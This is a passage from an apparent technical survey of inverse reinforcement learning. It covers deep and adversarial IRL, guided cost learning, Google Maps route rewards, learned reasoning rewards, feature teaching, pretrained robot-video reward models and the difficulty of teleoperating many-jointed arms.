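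Wulfmeier and colleagues found that, on Objectworld, the Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network needed more to reach the same accuracy. This held for both continuous and discrete features, and on new grids as well as the original ones. Linear maximum entropy IRL never captured the reward well, however many demonstrations it had.

They then designed *Binaryworld*, where the Gaussian process does worse than the network. Every square of a grid is randomly red or blue, and a state's nine features are the colours of the squares in the 3-by-3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing any one square in a block with four blue squares therefore changes the reward, to negative if the block now has five blue squares and to zero if it has three. This violates the kernel's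 assumption that similar features mean similar rewards. The Gaussian process has to see most of the 512 possible blocks, whereas a network can add up the blue squares in its first layer. With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward accurately, while the Gaussian process gave an overly smooth version that was wrong for blocks it had never encountered.

A flexible reward also doesn't need many parameters. In an earlier version of the work, *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a network with two hidden layers of three units each was enough for every task. With nine inputs, this network has 46 parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues chose its size by checking how well the learned rewards predicted held-out demonstrations. Even this small network began to overfit Objectworld as they added irrelevant colours.

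Wulfmeier and colleagues also removed the prepared features and gave a larger network only a map of which object was in which square, so it had to learn the spatial relationships. This network needed more demonstrations than the version with features to reach the same accuracy, but the gap in accuracy shrank as demonstrations were added. They suggest that the need for data will stop mattering for robots that collect data autonomously. That is optimistic, because even if a robot can record sensor readings by itself, a demonstration requires someone who can do the task.

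### Guided cost learning

Both methods so far require a manageable list of states and a model of how actions change them. A robot arm has infinitely many possible trajectories, and often nobody has a good model of the objects it touches. In this setting, the sum that normalises the Boltzmann model becomes an integral that no program can compute exactly. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from samples:

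$$Z = \int \exp(-c_\theta(\tau))\,d\tau \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Here a neural network computes $c_\theta$, a trajectory's cost, which is the negative of its return. The robot produces sample $\tau_j$ with probability density $q(\tau_j)$, and dividing by this density corrects for the robot producing some trajectories more often than others.

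The estimate is poor if the robot rarely produces good trajectories. The exponentials for the cup's three paths were 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which sum to 30.19. Suppose the robot samples the wide detour 1% of the time and the other two paths equally often. About 90% of batches of ten samples then contain no detour and give an estimate of around 10, while a batch with one detour gives about 210. The estimates average to the correct sum over many batches, but almost every batch is far off.

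The ideal robot would sample trajectories in proportion to $\exp(-c_\theta)$, which depends on the cost it is still learning. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the cost and the sampling together:

1. The robot carries out a few trajectories with its current policy (five at a time in the simulations).
2. The program adds them to all earlier samples and updates the network, lowering the cost of the demonstrations relative to that of the samples.
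3. The program changes the policy slightly so that it has a lower cost, and returns to step 1.

The samples used to estimate $Z$ also had to include demonstrations. Otherwise the program could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrated trajectories forever, because without samples near them the estimate of $Z$ would not rise.

A penalty on the size of the weights was not enough to control the network, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties on the cost itself. One penalises sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory:

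$$\sum_t \Big[\big(c_\theta(x_{t+1}) - c_\theta(x_t)\big) - \big(c_\theta(x_t) - c_\theta(x_{t-1})\big)\Big]^2.$$

The second penalty applies when the cost rises by more than a set margin between two steps of a demonstration, on the assumption that people make steady progress towards a goal. In simulation, a robot arm failed to put a peg in a hole whenever the first penalty was missing. The second helped in three of four test settings. Both penalties add structure that a designer of linear rewards would build into the features. Steady progress is a poor assumption for a task such as patrolling a building.

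The network for the peg task had about 16,000 parameters and learned from 20 demonstrations. In two other tasks, a real PR2 robot had to put a plate in a dish rack without breaking it and pour almonds into a cup whose position varied. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each by *kinesthetic teaching*, which means moving the robot's arm by hand. The table below gives the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup.

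| Method | Dish rack | Pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sampling method, network cost | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy learned with the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy from the finished cost | 100% | 34% |
| Guided cost learning, cost without hidden layers | not tested | 0% |

The learned cost worked poorly as a reusable reward. Performance was 84.7% when the program ran the whole procedure with the cup in its new position and could correct the cost with fresh samples, but 34% when it learned the cost once and then used it for a new cup position. Finn and colleagues conclude that on hard tasks the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. They also tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, but the demonstrations did not contain enough information to determine one.

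### GAIL and AIRL

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, also alternates between training a policy and training a network that scores it. The network, called a *discriminator*, estimates the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy receives more reward for actions with a higher $D$.

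The discriminator is useful only during training. Suppose the expert and the policy visit some state equally often, and the expert steps right on 90% of visits while the policy does so on 60%. The best discriminator gives a step to the right $D = 0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$ and a step to the left $D = 0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$, which pushes the policy towards the right. Once the policy also steps right 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both steps, so a new agent trained on this final discriminator would have nothing to optimise.

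Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, solves this problem by putting the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

When the policy matches the expert and $D$ is 0.5, $f$ must equal $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In the example, $f$ is −0.11 for right and −2.30 for left, so it still favors stepping right after training ends. But a reward of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ fails when the dynamics change, so AIRL splits $f$ into a reward $g(s)$ and a potential-based shaping term, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, and keeps only $g$. This recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, each action's outcome is deterministic, and the environment's states are suitably connected. Of the two methods, only AIRL is designed to produce a reward that another agent can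 use.

Neural network and Gaussian process rewards are now mainly of historical interest in robotics and control. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) notes that training a policy and a discriminator together can be unstable. ValueDICE (2020) and IQ-Learn (2021) avoid the discriminator by directly learning a value function or a *Q-function*, which gives the return available after each action. Large robot models such as OpenVLA copy demonstrated actions without learning a reward.

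### Why flexibility costs data

In deep maximum entropy IRL, each state's contribution to the gradient is the difference between the expert's visits and the visits expected under the model. If both are zero, the demonstrations affect that state's reward only through what the network learns from other states. Two networks with different starting weights can therefore fit the demonstrations equally well but assign different rewards to such states, just as the corridor rewards differed on the locked room. With a linear reward, every visit to any state informs the same few weights, so the program also has an estimate for unvisited states, though it may be wrong.

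A flexible reward needs more data when each observation gives information about a smaller range of feature values. Suppose the reward can change substantially over a quarter of each feature's range. Then two features give $4^2 = 16$ regions to learn about, five give 1,024, and the 19 numbers that describe the state in *Masked IRL* give about 275 billion. No set of demonstrations can cover that many. The problem is much smaller in practice because trajectories pass through few of the regions and most of the features don't matter. But the program has to learn which features matter, unless a person has already narrowed them down to, say, three relevant ones.

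Experts also avoid bad states, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad those states are. Lee, Choi and Oh proposed adding demonstrations of what not to do, and fitted a variant of the Gaussian process to both kinds of demonstration. For example, an owner could move the cup over the laptop once and label that movement a mistake.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

Another way to limit overfitting is to make the program less far-sighted. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, let the program use a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ below the expert's true one, $\gamma_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they bound the loss in value from $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs by

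$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that are optimal for some reward at horizon $\hat\gamma$. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with $\hat\gamma$. The second is the error from using a shorter horizon, which shrinks to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. An intermediate value of $\hat\gamma$ can therefore be best.

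The bound explains the direction of the effect but is too loose to predict its size. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone is $90R_{\max}$, and no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$. The argument that longer horizons allow more policies also needs a restriction on the reward. If the reward can depend freely on both state and action, any policy can be made optimal at every horizon by giving 1 to the actions it takes in each state and 0 to all other actions.

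Xu and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. They used grids of up to 225 squares in two of the four tasks and Objectworld in the others, with a true discount factor of $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ throughout. They trained on 80% of the data with each of 20 discount factors and picked the one that best predicted the expert's actions in the remaining 20%. For every amount of data, the best $\hat\gamma$ was below 0.99 and led to fewer wrong actions than the true value did.

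However, the best $\hat\gamma$ was high when demonstrations were scarcest, then fell, and rose again as they became plentiful. With very few demonstrations, looking ahead was the only way to work out what to do in states the expert never visited, so a longer horizon was worth some overfitting. The tests covered Ng and Russell's linear programming method and linear maximum entropy IRL, so they don't show how much a neural reward would gain. They also scored each policy in the environment where the demonstrations were given, so Skalse and Abate's warning that a wrong discount factor can distort the reward still applies when the reward is used in a different environment.

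### Routes for Google Maps

If a shortage of data is what holds flexible rewards back, they should win when data are plentiful. The Google Maps study is the best test of this. Barnes and colleagues had 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, on a road network of 200 million states. They compared three kinds of reward:

- a linear reward over features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type, with 3,900 parameters worldwide
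- a neural network over the same features, with 144,000 parameters
- a separate adjustment for every link in the road graph, with 360 million parameters and a penalty that keeps most adjustments at zero.

All three started from a hand-tuned reward based on travel time. Training worldwide took a lot of computation, so the comparison covered nine cities and their surroundings, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The table shows how often the best route under each reward matched the traveller's route exactly. All the learned rewards in the table were trained with the study's own method, which is related to maximum entropy IRL.

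| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One adjustment per link | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The neural network did little better than the linear reward, even with this much data. Its advantage for cars ranged from 0 to 0.9 percentage points across the study's four training methods, while that of the link adjustments ranged from 3.7 to 6.1. The network had only two hidden layers of 18 units, so a larger one might have done better. But a likelier explanation is that the features already described roads well but lacked information about particular places. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. The adjustment for that link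 corrected the error, which no function of the recorded features could have done.

The success of the link adjustments depended on the amount of data. Ziebart and colleagues had 1,850 training trips for more than 300,000 road segments in Pittsburgh, or about 0.006 trips per segment. Google had about 0.3 trips per adjustment, 50 times as many. An average car trip covered about 100 segments, so a typical link was driven around 30 times, though the number varied widely between busy and quiet roads. The Google study didn't vary the amount of data, so it can't show how few trips would have been enough.

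The adjustments also don't help on roads without data, because each belongs to a single link. The other parts of the reward were partly local too, so rewards from one region predicted routes less well in another. But because the same reward works for every destination, Google could calculate it once for each link and answer requests with an ordinary shortest-path search. The final worldwide version matched 49.6% of car routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned reward.

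The link adjustments alone were good at picking the best route but bad at estimating how probable other routes were. Their average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear reward and 2.9 for the network and adjustments together. This weakness matters if a robot has to predict what people will do, but not if it only needs the best plan.

### Language models

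Researchers have recently used adversarial IRL to train language models to reason. A demonstration is a written solution, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of one. The usual approach is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on the solutions. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead trained a discriminator on the solutions and used its output as a reward.

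A discriminator that only separates the expert's text from the model's can learn to recognize writing style instead of good reasoning. To prevent this, Fanconi and colleagues also counted the model's solutions as good examples if their final answers matched the expert's. The bad examples were the model's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors.

Fanconi and colleagues used three sets of demonstrations. People wrote the solutions in GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Language models wrote the solutions to the clinical questions in MedReason, which doctors then checked, and to the science questions in MMLU-Pro. They tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each set, and the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where one model reached 85.8% accuracy with the learned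 reward and 70.1% with fine-tuning. They tried three versions of the reward and counted the best one for each combination, which favours their method. Rewarding only the final token usually worked best. Rewarding every token gave more detailed feedback but made training less stable.

The learned reward was reusable to some extent. Using it to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and it usually transferred to other tasks and models. But much of its information may come from comparing final answers, which is close to having an answer key. The results are therefore weaker evidence for tasks such as writing an essay, which have no final answer to compare.

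More recent work also addresses such tasks. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a reward for verifiably correct answers with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations, so that the model also learns qualities that nobody specified. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses only a judge's estimate of whether an output is a reference sample, with no examples of reasoning. It also explains that many of these methods keep updating the reward during training because the model, as it improves, produces text unlike anything the reward model has seen. Finn and colleagues had the same difficulty with their pouring robot.

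In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues have a language model write reward functions as code, and use an evolutionary search to keep and improve those that best explain the expert's trajectories. They report accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated robots, a grid world with language instructions, and Android phone tasks. Code can express curves, combinations and conditions, and a person can read it and notice, for example, that it rewards slowing down on narrow roads instead of near schools.

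## Teaching features separately or taking them from pretrained models

A short list of features reduces the number of demonstrations a program needs, but someone has to write the list. Researchers have tried to get the features instead from a person who shows the robot what each feature means, judgements of which movements are alike, instructions in plain language, and models pretrained on large collections of robot video. Each of these methods replaces some of the demonstrations with another kind of data, so its value depends on how much of that data it needs and what the data leaves out.

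### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *feature trace*, a recording of a person moving the robot from a state where one feature is strong to a state where it is weak. To teach the arm about the laptop, the owner places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. This method was for a robot that lacks one feature, and Bobu and colleagues extended it in 2022 to a robot that starts with none.

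The owner doesn't have to give any numbers. The program assumes that the feature's value falls along the trace, so each state should have a higher value than every later one. The average trace in the experiments had 31 states, which gives $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ ordered pairs. A neural network $\phi$ with two layers of 64 units takes in the raw state and outputs the feature's value. The program trains it with a Boltzmann model of each pair:

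$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

Here $s \succ s'$ means that the feature is stronger in $s$ than in $s'$. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1, this probability is 0.73 and the pair adds $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ to the training loss. If the values are swapped, the pair adds 1.31. A few pairs wrongly ordered because a person's hand wobbled therefore have a limited effect on training.

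The order alone does not put different traces on the same scale. The network could output values from 9 down to 5 along one trace and from 4 down to 0 along another, so that a safe distance in one direction scored higher than a position right above the laptop. The program therefore also assumes that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. The full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

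The second sum covers every pair of starting states and every pair of end states, and each pair contributes least when its two values are equal. Ten traces give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 pairs in the second sum, so Bobu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 to stop the ordered pairs from dominating. A person who can't start or end a trace at an extreme can give a percentage of the feature's range instead.

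Most of the 4,650 pairs are redundant, since the 30 pairs of neighbouring states in a trace imply all its other pairs. Coverage matters more than the number of pairs. Bobu and colleagues note that giving the same trace ten times would be no better than giving it once.

The program learns each feature separately, then uses maximum entropy IRL to fit a reward that is linear in those features. This fit may need only a few demonstrations. The traces used to teach the features also cover bad states that experts avoid, such as holding a cup above a laptop.

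### How well people taught the features

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on an arm with seven joints. The raw state had 27 numbers, the three coordinates of each joint and of two objects. One of the six features they taught was closeness to the laptop:

$$\phi_{\text{laptop}} = \max(0.3 - d,\; 0),$$

where $d$ is the horizontal distance in metres between the hand and the laptop. They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

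When an expert taught the features, four traces were enough for the laptop feature and for height above the table. The hardest feature had a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value in the space between them. From ten traces, the network learned this feature's general shape but not its details. It learned the details when the researchers reduced the raw state to nine numbers, the coordinates of the hand and the two objects. The other 18 numbers, which described the rest of the arm, had interfered with learning because they were correlated with the position of the hand.

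Twelve novices, all with a technical background, then taught three features each, with ten traces per feature. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The gap between novices and expert was not statistically significant ($p = 0.10$), but with 12 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

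### Taught features against deep IRL

The main comparison was with deep maximum entropy IRL, which learned a reward directly from the same 27 numbers. The true reward depended first on height above the table alone, then also on the laptop, and finally also on closeness to a person. Demonstrations averaged 64 states, so deep IRL always had more recorded states to learn from.

| True reward | Data for deep IRL | Data for taught features | States recorded |
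|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 demonstrations | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 640 against 374 |
| Table and laptop | 20 demonstrations | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 1,280 against 748 |
| Table, laptop and person | 30 demonstrations | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,920 against 1,122 |

When an expert taught the features, the learned rewards were more accurate than deep IRL's if the true reward had two or three features. Deep IRL learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to trade them off against the other features. On the one-feature reward, deep IRL became as accurate once it had enough demonstrations, and the paths it planned were as good. Across all three rewards, the difference in path quality was not significant. It became significant when the researchers left out the one-feature reward, so the evidence that teaching features improves behaviour is weaker than the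 evidence that it makes the reward more accurate.

Rewards built from taught features no longer reliably beat deep IRL when the features came from novices instead of an expert. The test favoured deep IRL, which learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, while the novices had used a mouse. But a household robot would have to learn from novices, and errors in each taught feature carry over into the reward. The novices' features beat deep IRL in an easier test, where the robot already had all but one of the features.

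The deep IRL baseline had only thirty demonstrations, which is few for a neural network, and Bobu and colleagues accept that it might overcome its weaknesses with more. Their experiments therefore support teaching features when data is scarce, but they don't show how many extra demonstrations a set of traces could replace. The true reward was also always a weighted sum of exactly the features that the teacher taught. An owner who also cared about speed but forgot to teach it would get the errors that a missing feature usually causes.

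The method also requires the person to know which feature to teach. That is a fair assumption when someone has just pushed the arm away from a laptop and knows why, but it is less safe when someone is designing a reward from scratch. The study with novices didn't test it, because the researchers told them what to teach. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate a feature as abstract as comfort, and that a rule with a sharp boundary is awkward to teach through a gradual movement.

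The program was given the positions of the objects, which a real robot would have to get from a camera, and the researchers did not test it on images. Even without images, networks often learned accidental correlations when the raw state was a full list of 97 joint angles, positions and rotations. The researchers therefore chose a shorter list by hand and trained each feature on positions alone or on rotations alone. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right in about 85% of experiments. The method still relied on people to choose some of the inputs, though not to write the features.

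### Judgements of similarity

People may be unable to name what they care about but still see that two movements are alike. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to learn all the features at once. A person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. Two paths that keep the cup low and far from the laptop should count as similar even if one goes left and the other right.

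A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, which serve as its features. Let $d$ be the squared distance between two such lists. For each answer, the program takes one of the two similar trajectories as $A$, the other as $P$ and the odd one out as $N$, and computes the loss

$$\max\big(d(A, P) - d(A, N) + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

It then swaps $A$ and $P$ and adds the result. The loss is zero only if the similar pair is closer together than either is to the odd one out, by a margin of at least $\alpha$. Suppose there is a single feature, $\alpha$ is 1, the similar trajectories are at 0 and 1, and the odd one out is at 2. With the trajectory at 0 as $A$, the term is $\max(1 - 4 + 1, 0) = 0$. With the trajectory at 1 as $A$, it is $\max(1 - 1 + 1, 0) = 1$, so training moves that trajectory closer to its partner or further from the odd one out.

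The answers contain no information about which trajectories are good, so the same features can be used for people with opposite preferences. Each person then needs to provide only enough data to learn a reward from those features. In these experiments, the data were comparisons between trajectories.

In simulation, Bobu and colleagues gave the program between 100 and 1,000 similarity answers. For a robot arm whose trajectories were lists of 2,037 numbers, rewards built on features learned from 100 answers did no better than chance. With 1,000 answers, the features led to more accurate rewards than the alternatives, which included features learned without any human data and features learned from other people's preferences. Networks pretrained on preferences often did worse than networks with random starting weights, because they had learned quantities that correlated with the training preferences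 and made them less accurate on new ones.

Ten people then gave 100 similarity answers each for a simulated arm with two relevant features, the distances to the table and the laptop. Features learned from the pooled answers predicted the true ones about twice as well as those from a random network. The rewards learned for individual people also improved, though by less than in the simulations. The benefit was about the same for a person whose own similarity answers were left out, so a new user might not have to give any.

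Similarity questions become hard when several features change at once. A path may match a second path in height and a third in distance from the laptop, so the person answering has to decide which feature matters more. Some participants said they had trouble with this, which suggests their answers partly reflected preferences. The researchers had also described both features in advance, so the study doesn't show that the method can discover features nobody has mentioned.

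### Instructions in plain language

The instruction "stay away from the laptop" rules out many rewards at once, including any that depend on the table. Hwang and colleagues used language models to add such information to IRL. Each demonstration comes with an instruction. GPT-4o is given the instruction and a description of the 19-number state, and labels each number as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, the correct set of labels, or *mask*, keeps only the three coordinates of the arm's hand and the three of the laptop.

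The program then trains a neural network reward on the demonstrations, with an added penalty for depending on anything irrelevant:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to number $j$. The penalty rises if changing the table's height changes the reward for avoiding the laptop. Dividing each of the six relevant numbers into four ranges, as in the earlier estimate, gives only 4,096 regions to learn about.

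A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero. This works well when the mask is perfect, but if the language model wrongly discards a number, the reward can never use it. The penalty only discourages using that number, so the demonstrations can outweigh a mistake. In the experiments, setting numbers to zero worked poorly with the language model's masks, particularly with more demonstrations, while the penalty still helped.

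The simulated preferences depended on up to five features, such as the distance to the person's face and the angle of the mug. The program trained on 40 preferences, with up to ten demonstrations of each, and then adapted to 30 new ones. On average, a method that used the instructions only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Both methods used the instructions, so this figure doesn't measure the improvement over ordinary deep IRL.

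People also give incomplete instructions. If the owner says only "stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, infers what the owner was avoiding by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. It found the right instruction 76% of the time. Masks based on clear instructions kept every relevant number, but about a fifth of what they kept was irrelevant. Masks based on vague instructions left out 9% of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of what they kept was irrelevant. Clarifying the vague instructions first reduced the irrelevant share to 30%, but the masks then left out 12% of the relevant numbers.

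Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. For preferences outside the training set, the program needed only an instruction. The gap between the trajectories it picked and the best available ones was 45% smaller than with the method without masks.

In the main tests, the instructions covered everything that mattered. But an owner who says "stay away from the laptop" may also want the cup kept upright and think this too obvious to mention. A correct mask for that instruction marks the hand's rotation as irrelevant, and the penalty then pushes the reward to ignore the cup's tilt, even though the cup stayed upright in the demonstrations. A mask also cannot add a quantity that is missing from the state.

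### Reward models pretrained on robot video

The most ambitious approach is to train one reward model on videos of many robots and tasks, and then apply it to a new task from a written instruction. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) all present such models, which take an instruction and a video of a robot's attempt as input.

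| Model | Robot data for training | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND (Zhang and colleagues) | About 356,000 trajectories from many robots, plus about 5 demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks on the robot in question | Progress at each frame, from 0 to 1 |
| RoboReward (Lee and colleagues) | 45,072 videos with instructions and scores | One score from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt |
| Robometer (Liang and colleagues) | More than 1 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people | Progress at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two attempts is better |

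These figures don't include the much larger collections of images and text used to train the models' components. RoboReward and Robometer both start from Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and language.

None of the three uses the Boltzmann model to infer a reward. ReWiND and Robometer treat time as progress. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, they label frame $t$ as $t/T$. Nobody has to annotate the frames by hand, which is why the data sets can be so large. But the label keeps rising even if a demonstrator pauses halfway, so it is accurate only if people move steadily towards the goal. Finn and colleagues had built the same assumption into guided cost learning.

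An owner also wants more than progress towards finishing a task. Under RoboReward's scoring guide, the score is based on the final state, so an arm that carries coffee over a laptop and sets it down in the right place would get the full 5 points for "bring me the coffee". The owner could add "without passing over the laptop" to the instruction, but would have to think of it first, as with any list of features. Pretrained models therefore come closer to replacing a hand-written test for success than to learning one person's preferences.

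### Making failures from successful videos

A robot fails most of the time while it is still learning, but the large video collections contain mostly successes. A model trained only on successes can learn to give later frames higher rewards regardless of what they show. The three groups addressed this by generating failures automatically.

Zhang and colleagues play part of a video backwards. Suppose a ten-frame video shows an arm picking up a cup. The program might keep the first six frames and then add frames 5, 4 and 3, so that the arm seems to drop the cup. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. ReWiND was tested on ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.82 with the rewound videos and 0.56 without them.

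Lee and colleagues create artificial failures in two ways. They keep a video but change its instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to show partly finished tasks. With both kinds of artificial failure, the smaller of their two models was wrong by an average of 0.85 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.45 points without either.

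Liang and colleagues also use real failures. Judging how far a failed attempt got at each moment is hard, but a successful attempt at the same task is clearly better. They therefore train the model to pick the better of two videos as well as to predict progress. The pairs come from existing labels and need no new human judgements. They evaluated the models with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On 976 new trajectories from three institutions, a model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

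A reward model that tracks progress well in successful videos may still be bad at judging failures. The progress-only version of Robometer made predictions that had a correlation of 0.93 with time in successful videos, yet it ranked failures poorly. When Zhang and colleagues trained ReWiND without the roughly one hundred demonstrations from the robot's own environment, it followed successful videos of new tasks about as well as before, but its ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.18. Removing the 356,000 trajectories from other robots lowered that score only to 0.76. The local demonstrations therefore helped ReWiND recognise failures more than the larger collection did, while the larger collection helped it with new tasks and new wordings.

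### What a new task still needs

None of these models requires demonstrations of a new task, but the robot has to practise, starting from a reasonable policy. With ReWiND, a two-armed robot practised five tasks for about an hour each, and its average success rate rose from 12% to 68%. Two of the five tasks came from the training set. A person had to reset the scene and tell the program when the robot had succeeded. Practice did not help when the starting policy confidently did the wrong thing.

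Lee and colleagues compared their larger reward model with a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A robot arm practised two tasks in settings that were not in the model's training data, and the researchers then tested it 20 times on each task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
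| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a 2025 Google model for reasoning about physical scenes. RoboReward did far better than it and came close to the person on the drawer task, but with 20 trials, the gap between 80% and 90% is only two trials.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer against the smaller RoboReward model. A robot that started with a 20% success rate on a task reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, and 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. Robometer's success predictions determined when an attempt or a stage was over, so a person only had to reset the scene.

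The accuracy of these models varies widely between settings. RoboReward had the lowest average error of 22 models on its own benchmark, at 0.67 points, but its error was 1.39 points on videos of one two-armed robot. ReWiND failed to follow a successful demonstration in which two arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of two-armed robots in the large collection and a camera angle that hid the sponge. When Robometer was tested on detecting failures in a new setting, its *F1 score*, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel.

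*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), an independent test of Robometer, also found uneven performance. Robometer judged success almost perfectly on one set of simulated tasks, probably because its training data included similar ones, but did worse on two other sets.

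## Why people demonstrate poorly on robots with many joints

A person has to steer the robot to produce a demonstration, and Bıyık and colleagues argue that people do this badly when the robot has many degrees of freedom. How badly they do it depends mostly on how they control the robot. A person can often show a clean path by moving a seven-joint arm by hand, but may be unable to show the same path with a joystick.

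### Seven quantities and two axes

A person placing a robot's gripper has to set three numbers for its position and three for its rotation. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. Software can work out the joint angles from these numbers, so the person doesn't have to think about each joint. But an ordinary joystick has only two axes, so its user has to control the seven numbers in groups, called *modes*, and press a button to switch between them. A two-axis joystick needs at least four modes, and one that also twists, which gives it a third axis, needs at least three. Some systems use more. The two-axis joystick in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) had five.

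For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used a wheelchair-mounted arm at home every day. All three had trouble changing modes. They often gave up on tasks such as eating and relied on a caregiver instead, and they found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in.

The researchers then asked six able-bodied people to use a similar arm, controlled with a three-axis joystick, to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a jar. The participants spent 17.4% of their time changing modes while the arm stood still. They changed modes more than 100 times on average over about half an hour, but didn't get significantly faster at it. One of them said that "circular motion is hard". To pour, the robot's hand has to move along an arc while it tilts, but the joystick controls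 position and rotation in different modes, so the user has to alternate between small moves and small turns.

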